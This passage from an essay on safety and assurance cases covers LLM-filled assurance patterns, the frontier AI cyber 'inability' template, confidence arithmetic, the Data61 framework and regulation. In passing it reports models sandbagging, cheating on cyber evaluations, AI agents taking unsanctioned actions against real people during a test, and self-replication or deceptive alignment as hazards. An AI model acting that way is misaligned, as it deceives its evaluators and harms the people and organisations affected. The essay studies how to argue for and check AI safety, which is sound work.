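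Field experience is hard to interpret without a comparison. In the Aspen project, described in *Continuously revised assurance cases with stakeholders' cross-validation*, developers, operators and users used assurance cases in Goal Structuring Notation to argue about a system's dependability throughout its life. The service still failed during the experiment. The paper rightly points out that this doesn't prove the method weak, since systems also fail after regulators have checked them. By the same reasoning, a period without failures would not have proved that the method works well.

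Habli and colleagues outline a possible design for a better study. Researchers would compare three ways of justifying aircraft software: an explicit safety case, a detailed hazard log, and the documents that DO-178C requires. They would use surveys, interviews and observation to assess how well engineers understood the software's contribution to hazards, then count safety events caused by software over five years of operation.

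Safety events are so rare that even five years may not be enough to show whether a better method worked. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that a fleet flies 20,000 hours a year and averages one event per 100,000 hours, or one every five years. Its chance of going five years without an event is about 37%. A method that halved the rate would raise that chance only to 61%, so a clean record would be weak evidence that the method had worked. This is a good reason to measure the engineers' understanding as well, although better understanding is only useful if it leads to a safer system.

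Habli and colleagues also expect the answer to depend on the system. They suggest that a more rigorous and clearer argument might make very little difference to conventional wheel-braking software in a piloted aircraft, but might reduce safety events for software that autonomously taxis an unmanned aircraft. If so, an average over all safety cases would hide the most useful result. A company is unlikely to pay for two complete safety efforts on the same system just to compare them. They therefore think careful observation of real projects is more practical than controlled experiments, though experiments would be preferable.

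They don't conclude that safety cases are useless. There are plausible reasons to expect benefits, and most other safety activities have not passed this test either. One reason is that engineers learn by building a case. Habli and colleagues suggest that this learning may depend on the manual work that researchers often treat as a weakness. If so, automating that work could remove some of the benefit.

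### Language models that fill in patterns

Before language models existed, software could fill in patterns with details from engineering models of the system, or from tables that matched each gap to a document. Odu, Belle and colleagues point out in *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024) that these tools depend on particular ways of designing systems, and that a poorly maintained table can leave out important evidence. They tested whether two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, could fill in patterns from text.

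The researchers rewrote each pattern as a list of logical statements recording which claim supports which, where there are gaps to fill in, and how often an element may repeat. They had patterns and finished human-written cases for five systems. In the main experiments, they used one system as a worked example and tested two models on the other four. They tried eight combinations of instructions, examples and background information, and ran each combination five times per system and model, producing 320 assurance cases (8 × 4 × 2 × 5).

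Without a pattern or other help, the models did very badly. The best median score for similarity in meaning to the human case was 0.23, where 1 means identical. With patterns they did much better, and GPT-4o usually beat GPT-4 Turbo. The best setup overall combined a worked example, information about the system, and an explanation of the logical statements. Two members of the research team also rated the cases from this setup on a scale from 1 (totally reasonable) to 5 (unreasonable). GPT-4o's results were:

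| System | Match to human wording | Similarity in meaning | Average ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 0.77 | 0.92 | 2.0 and 2.0 |
| Underwater vehicle | 0.80 | 0.92 | 3.2 and 2.4 |
| Infusion pump | 0.22 | 0.73 | 3.8 and 3.2 |
| IM Software | 0.10 | 0.71 | 3.0 and 2.4 |

The infusion pump had the worst ratings, and its pattern had the most gaps (21, compared with eight to ten for the others). When a pattern called for "one or more" of an element, the models also often produced a different number from the human author. The human-written case for the underwater vehicle had 24 elements, while in one run GPT-4o's had 42 and GPT-4 Turbo's had 18. Odu and colleagues concluded that people should stay involved. In a master's thesis with the same title, Odu (2024) extended the work to Baidu's Apollo self-driving software and again recommended a semi-automatic approach.

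The similarity scores measure how closely a case resembles one that a human wrote, not whether it is true. If the human author had wrongly claimed that an aircraft had a fire detector, a model would have scored higher for repeating the mistake than for correcting it. Adding "not" before "the installed" in "the analysed code is the installed code" reverses the claim, but the two sentences still have a similarity of √(11/12), or about 0.96, on a simple version of the measure that only counts words. That is higher than any system's score in the table.

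When the researchers gave the models no information about the system, GPT-4o still scored 0.91 for the collision-avoidance case, almost the same as with the information. Its training data may have included something about the system, but much of the similarity must come from text that was already in the pattern. For the infusion pump, whose pattern has many gaps, the score fell as low as 0.27 without the information. So a nearly complete pattern can make a case look right even if its author, whether a model or a person, has very little information about the system.

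Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, re-examined GPT-4o's cases from this experiment and another. They concluded that the model reproduced the content of human cases more reliably than the links between claims. For Odu and colleagues' cases, they matched 75% of the human elements to generated ones, but link agreement scored only about 0.50. I would not put much weight on this comparison. The matching formula sets no minimum similarity, so a generated case could do well just by having enough elements. The data also lacked links for the generated cases, and Ikhwantri and Marijan had GPT-4o add them afterwards. Their finding that a trained classifier could distinguish human cases from generated ones very accurately is more solid. The classifier could help a regulator decide which cases to inspect more closely,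 but, as they say, it doesn't assess whether an argument is valid.

GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo are now far behind the best models, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with current ones. Current models would very probably handle the notation and the repeated elements much better. It would then take little effort to produce a case that conforms to its pattern, and a reviewer could infer even less from conformity about how much work the developer had done.

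Whether the model can access the system matters more. Odu and colleagues took the background information from the publications that described their example systems, so the models did not have to check whether it was true. For the second pump, a model with only the old case and the new product's description could write a fluent statement that the analyser's settings were correct. A model with access to the code, the compiler and the analyser could compare the integer sizes, rerun the analysis and report the overflow. An experiment on current models should therefore include some gaps where the evidence is missing or the side condition is false, and count how often the model leaves them open.

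## Templates for frontier AI safety cases

A safety case template is only useful if its outline argument is sound. A committee writing a template for infusion pumps can draw on decades of engineering and many reports of past failures. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have nothing comparable. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that the methodology was at an early stage and needed more research before anyone could establish best practices. In August 2024, the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, wrote that it did not know how much structure was appropriate for AI safety cases.

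Templates could still draw on some existing practice. Developers were already testing models for dangerous capabilities and releasing them if the results looked reassuring. This relied on an implicit argument from test results to safety, and writing that argument down would at least let people criticise it.

### The cyber inability template

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, did this for offensive cyber capabilities. The team came from the UK institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Theirs is an inability argument, which claims that a system could not cause serious harm even without any safeguards. Simplified, one branch goes like this:

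- Top claim: deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk.
- Risk model: the system cannot make a technical non-expert as effective as a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure.
- Proxy tasks: the system cannot raise a non-expert to an apprentice's score on two sets of practice problems, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them.
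- Evaluation: the scores stayed below that threshold in every test setup.

A risk model combines an attacker, a method and a target. The proxy tasks are safe substitutes for real attacks. The template uses "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. These are easy to grade because the solver either finds the string or doesn't.

Each step replaces a claim with one that is easier to test, so each needs side conditions. The practice problems have to predict success in real attacks. The thresholds have to match what non-experts and apprentices can actually do. Ideally, evaluators would measure this in experiments, although volunteers may be less motivated than real attackers. Evaluators also have to elicit the system's full ability, for example by improving the prompts, giving it tools, or fine-tuning it (training it further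 on examples of the task). A low score after half-hearted elicitation is very weak evidence of inability. The developer must also rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly.

The template divides attacks into conventional and novel ones. This covers every attack by definition, but it puts all the unfamiliar ones in one branch. Nobody can test a model on a type of attack that nobody has thought of, so the developer monitors for new attacks after release, revises the safety case if one appears, and takes the system offline if necessary. Goemans and colleagues give two defeaters for this branch: harm could occur faster than the developer can respond, and developers have strong incentives not to shut down a product. If the developer has released the model for anyone to download, it can't effectively take the model offline.

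Another weak point is the focus on the "easiest" risk models. Goemans and colleagues reason that a system unable to help with the least sophisticated attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. That is sensible for people, who usually learn easy skills first, but a model may fail at something an apprentice finds simple and still be useful to an expert. Skill tiers also miss changes in scale. An expert who can attack 1,000 organisations instead of ten is much more dangerous but still in the same tier. The team acknowledges this problem and leaves it to future research.

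The top claim was unsettled. Goemans and colleagues left "unacceptable" without a number because they thought nobody could reliably evaluate a numerical limit for frontier AI. A month earlier, an illustrative sketch by Buhl and colleagues had set the limit at a one in ten million chance per year of an event killing at least 1,000 people. The two papers share two authors. Neither group claimed to have a finished safety case, so the papers don't contradict each other, but a committee would have to settle what "unacceptable" means before it could endorse a template.

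### When the model becomes more capable

Much of the outline still applies to a new model. The developer still has to link the top claim to risk models, tasks and results, and the defeaters are still worth checking. Measurements of how well human apprentices do on the tasks may also remain useful. But the developer needs new test results and new evidence of good elicitation, because a new model may respond to different prompts and tools.

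The inability claim stops being true once models become much more capable. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models began completing apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and expert-level tasks, which typically require at least ten years of experience, in 2025. In 2026, the institute reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations from start to finish. Completing some expert tasks does not show that a model would pass a threshold on a whole set, but it is now very hard to believe that the strongest models could not help a non-expert reach apprentice level. A developer who filled in the template correctly for such a model would find that the claim is false.

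The AI Security Institute expected this and warned, in a post accompanying its paper *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, that confidence in the argument should fall as test results approach the thresholds. Developers would then need to argue, for example, that safeguards prevent misuse. In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) similarly rated inability arguments as practical and potentially strong, but weak in "scalability", because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous capabilities.

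Elicitation has also become harder. Goemans and colleagues discuss prompts, tools and fine-tuning in detail, but not how much computing a model may use on each attempt. The institute has since found that raising this limit changes the measured capability. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A developer could therefore follow the template's elicitation advice and still underestimate the model by allowing too little computing per attempt. The institute also found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations in 2026, so a score may not measure the skill the task was meant to test.

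The template's risk models also assume a human attacker. Goemans and colleagues mention AI systems acting on their own as a "speculative" topic for later work. In 2026, the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. A complete safety case could cover such behaviour in a separate branch on loss of control, but it also affects the cyber branch, because running the evaluation can now be hazardous. The developer must therefore argue that the test environment will contain the model.

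### Why high confidence was hard to reach

Even where the inability claim is plausible, somebody has to decide how sure to be of it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied Assurance 2.0 to the cyber template. They took a small part of the branch on novel attacks and expanded it into claims with deadlines:

- Claim: the developer can detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days.
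- Subclaims: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within five more, and the developer takes the system offline within one day of the safety claim becoming false.

The deadlines add up to seven days, so the subclaims guarantee the claim if the side condition on the step holds. Each subclaim also rests on an item of evidence with its own side condition, which makes seven components that could each be wrong.

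Barrett and colleagues combined the doubts in two ways. If the components are independent, the confidence in the claim is the product of the confidence in each. The more cautious method adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1. With p as the confidence in each of the seven components, an overall confidence of 95% requires

p^7 = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9927, or

1 − 7(1 − p) = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9929.

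With either method, the developer needs to be about 99.3% sure of every component. With lower illustrative figures, including 60% for detecting an attack within a day, the product method gave an overall confidence of 20% and the cautious method gave zero. The fragment is only a small part of a safety case, and by the same reasoning, a case with 70 components would need about 99.93% for each.

These requirements depend partly on the assumptions. Barrett and colleagues say that both methods assume independence, but the cautious one doesn't need to, because adding up the doubts gives a valid lower limit on confidence however the components are related. If all seven components were true or false together, 95% confidence in each would be enough. Real cases probably fall between independence and this extreme, since the same team and budget may support the monitoring, the revision and the shutdown.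 Both methods also give more thorough cases lower scores, because every extra claim with any doubt attached reduces overall confidence, even if the developer added it to make a hidden assumption explicit.

The more serious difficulty, which better arithmetic won't fix, is that nobody has a good basis for the 99.3% figure. To estimate the chance of detecting a novel attack within a day, an expert has to judge attacks that don't exist yet. Assurance 2.0 calls for a risk assessment of any remaining doubt, but the template relies on monitoring precisely because nobody can foresee these attacks well enough to assess them.

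A different argument might justify more confidence. If two independent lines of support are each 80% likely to succeed, we can be 96% confident that at least one will. Barrett and colleagues suggest looking for structures of this kind. A developer could also make a weaker claim, such as a limit on the probability of a given amount of harm, and be more confident in it.

They also propose using language models in place of human experts in a Delphi exercise, a structured way of collecting and revising estimates. This would be easier for others to repeat than a meeting of human experts, but models with similar training may give the same wrong answer. The team found that producing the numbers was difficult but that the process could improve the case, so the exercise is worth doing without relying heavily on the result.

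### The Data61 framework

Goemans and colleagues covered one danger. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* has a much broader aim, which is to supply reusable parts for AI safety cases in general. Most of its authors work at Data61, part of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They reviewed 112 studies and sorted what they found into types:

- **Claims** may state that a system is safe outright or at least as safe as something else, that it is safe within stated limits, or that it is safe because it cannot do certain things. That inability may come from controls, such as blocked internet access, or from the model itself.
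- **Arguments** may appeal to layers of protection, a comparison, an estimate of risk, an explanation of what caused past failures, limits on capability, or compliance with a recognised framework.
- **Evidence** may come from tests, benchmarks against people or other systems, risk models, experts, mathematical proof, field data, or study of the model's internal workings.

The categories overlap deliberately, and they mainly help people notice what kind of support a claim needs. One sample argument rests on the premises that a system adheres to the company's safety framework and that no system following the framework poses unacceptable risks. The argument is valid, but nearly all the doubt is about the second premise. Buhl and colleagues likewise write that a safety case must justify the developer's framework as well as show that the developer followed it.

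Four patterns combine these types for common problems:

- **Discovery-driven evaluation** is for systems whose capabilities emerge only in testing. The developer limits what the system can do, explains and fixes each new hazard, and measures the remaining risk.
- **Marginal risk without ground truth** is for tasks with no known right answers. The developer argues that the system is no worse than an accepted alternative.
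- **Continuous evolution** is for systems that keep changing. After each update, the developer shows that safety has not become worse and that somebody has approved the revised case.
- **Threshold comparison** is for systems that must meet several numerical limits. The developer explains how to combine the limits and which one takes priority if they conflict.

These are closer to patterns, in the sense used here, than to complete templates, because a developer would still have to choose the comparator, the measurements and most of the side conditions.

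The Data61 team gives three reasons why bespoke cases do not scale to AI: the speed of change, the variety of evidence and the inexperience of the people responsible. When systems change quickly, a template avoids the waste of redesigning the argument for every update, but that is all it saves, because the continuous-evolution pattern still requires new evidence each time. The variety of evidence is, if anything, a reason for a flexible argument. Inexperience is the strongest reason, although inexperienced teams are also the least able to tell when a side condition is false.

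The strength of the argument that bespoke cases do not scale also depends on who is writing the case. Thousands of companies and government departments may deploy AI, and few could afford specialists to design an argument for each use. The objection is weaker for frontier developers, because there are far fewer of them, they have large budgets, and failures of the systems they release could be much more serious. The paper doesn't measure what bespoke cases cost either group.

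### What the tender case study can show

The Data61 team tried the marginal-risk pattern on a pilot system that helps a government evaluate suppliers' bids for contracts. Two people normally score each bid independently and then settle their differences. In the pilot, GPT-4o replaced one of them. The claim was that the new process is at least as "safe, fair, and reliable" as the old one.

The team prepared 200 synthetic tender cases for a pair of humans and a human-AI pair to assess. The two humans were inconsistent 3.0% of the time on average, and the human and the AI 2.8%. The paper concludes that the government can safely adopt the system, with continued monitoring.

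The difference of 0.2 percentage points is tiny for 200 cases. If we treat the rates as simple proportions from separate samples, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about ±3.3 points. The result gives no real evidence that the AI is better, and is compatible with the AI being slightly worse.

The threshold is also confusing. The paper sets a 5% limit on how much additional inconsistency the AI may introduce, which would apply to the difference of −0.2 points, but then compares that limit with the AI pair's total rate of 2.8%. The system passes either test. However, a limit of five extra points would allow inconsistency to rise from 3% to 8%, which few people would describe as "no worse".

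Consistency is also a poor measure of fairness or correctness. If the human and the AI both favour bids with polished writing, they will agree but treat some suppliers unfairly. An AI that always guessed the human's score would be perfectly consistent but add nothing to the evaluation. The team says it also measured fairness and the quality of justifications, but it reports a figure only for inconsistency.

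The case study shows that people can use the pattern to produce an orderly argument about a realistic system. Nobody wrote a bespoke argument for comparison, so the study can't establish whether the pattern works better, and a tender system provides little evidence about catastrophic risks. The study also illustrates how a filled-in pattern can look complete even when the number in one of its gaps measures something other than what the argument requires.

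### Should safety cases become hard standards?

If templates are this easy to fill in badly, regulators might prefer fixed rules. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators start with soft guidelines on how they will assess safety cases, then turn these into hard standards, meaning requirements that a system either meets or doesn't. They are inconsistent about how far regulators should go, recommending this "where appropriate" in their list of recommendations but "to the greatest extent possible" in the detailed discussion.

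Their example from aviation is a rule that a navigation system must locate the aircraft to within ten nautical miles with a specified reliability. Their AI example is Anthropic's commitment that, if a model can survive and copy itself on the internet, the company will secure its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Clymer and colleagues argue for this commitment on the grounds that a system is probably safe if it cannot replicate, or if its weights are secure and the company monitors what it does on the company's servers.

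They want regulators to keep the link between each rule and its argument explicit, which would avoid one of the main faults of DO-178C. An explicit link also makes this rule's limits easy to see. The argument covers escape but not misuse, since a model that can't copy itself might still help an amateur attack a power grid.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) reject the recommendation. They reply that safety cases are dynamic documents and "not templates which are thereafter hardened into rules". They argue that turning safety cases into rigid standards would undermine the goal-setting regulation that gave them their purpose.

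The cyber template considerably strengthens their objection. Suppose a regulator had made the apprentice threshold a legal limit in late 2024. Leading models were completing expert-level tasks within about a year, so the regulator would have had to either ban them regardless of their safeguards or stop enforcing the limit. A developer under a goal-setting regime could have switched to an argument about safeguards.

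But that freedom is also the best reason for Clymer and colleagues' proposal. A developer whose model passes the apprentice threshold has an incentive to decide that the threshold was too cautious. Critics of Britain's offshore regime worried about similar discretion. A fixed rule could work as a trigger instead of a ban, as Anthropic's commitment on weights does. Once a model passed the threshold, the developer could no longer rely on the inability argument and would need an accepted argument about safeguards before release.

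The two sides are closer than the quotation suggests. Feakins and colleagues would welcome industry standards for particular hazards, like the automotive safety levels in ISO 26262, and they want more research on argument patterns for language models. The two sides still disagree, mostly about which parts to standardize. Rules about when an argument expires, who must check the elicitation, and whether to report the computing budget leave the developer free to change the argument, and they should last longer than rules that name a set of tasks and a passing score.

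### Company practice and the law in late 2026

Most companies' written policies are safety frameworks that cover all their frontier models. They describe which capabilities the company considers dangerous, how it will test for them, and what it will do if a model has them. A safety case applies to one system and has to explain why those measures are enough. In 2024, Google DeepMind proposed using safety cases for future systems, and Anthropic said safety case methods had inspired changes to its policy.

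The detailed arguments published since then, such as DeepMind's scheming case and Anthropic's misalignment assessments, have mostly been bespoke. These examples don't concern cyber misuse, so they don't test the 2024 template.

The UK AI Security Institute offers material that developers can adapt, including the cyber template and a May 2025 example safety case for safeguards against misuse. The latest post that its blog labels "Safety Cases" is from February 2025, although the work may continue under other labels. In October 2026, almost two years after the cyber template, the institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out the practices it considers most urgent and how it will work with industry and others to develop them.

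The law does not supply a ready-made argument either. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, comes closest to requiring a safety case. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model covered, justifying why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, describing the safety margins, and giving the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The code provides more than a list of headings, but companies still have to devise the reasoning, much as they do under UL 4600.

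California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, is closer to a list of headings. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they handle matters such as capability thresholds, mitigations and outside assessment. They must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. The Act does not set out how to argue from those assessments to the conclusion that the model is safe enough.

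### Who could endorse an AI template?

The cyber template has already had some scrutiny from a wider community. People from two organisations wrote it, and more than 20 people, including Robin Bloomfield, are thanked for feedback. But the people who commented on a draft did not necessarily approve it, and its authors call it a "proof of concept".

It is also unclear whose approval should count. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without much of what safety engineers mean by it. In their view, a safety case should cover a system from early development until retirement, whereas AI researchers concentrate on whether a finished model is safe to release. They also object that the cyber template supports its claim about novel attacks directly with evidence, with no argument linking the two. Barrett and colleagues had already partly filled this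 gap with their claims about deadlines, which makes it a good example of a flaw that wider review can find and fix.

Feakins and colleagues' own outline is quite different from a safety case based on capability tests. Its top claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. This claim is divided into two hazardous events, deceptive alignment and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, the developer argues that it has controls in place during development, at deployment and afterwards. A committee would have to choose between the two structures or find a way to combine them.

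Such a committee would need frontier developers, because they have the models and most of the data. They also have the most to gain from a template that is easy to satisfy, so they shouldn't be able to approve one alone. Safety engineers could test the reasoning, and security specialists could judge whether the practice problems resemble real attacks. Government institutes could contribute test results from several companies, though an institute that helped write a template could not judge it independently. The institutes already have an international network, which met in Seoul in 2026 to continue outlining best practice for evaluations, but not for whole safety arguments.

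Secrecy makes endorsement harder than it was for pumps. Goemans and colleagues note that governments may not disclose some methods of attack, so a public committee could miss an important risk model. Publishing the test problems would also let developers train models on them. The committee could publish the claims, reasoning and side conditions for anyone to challenge, and a smaller group with security clearance could check the attack methods and test problems. The endorsement would need to state which parts each group had examined and how capable a model could become before the approval lapsed.
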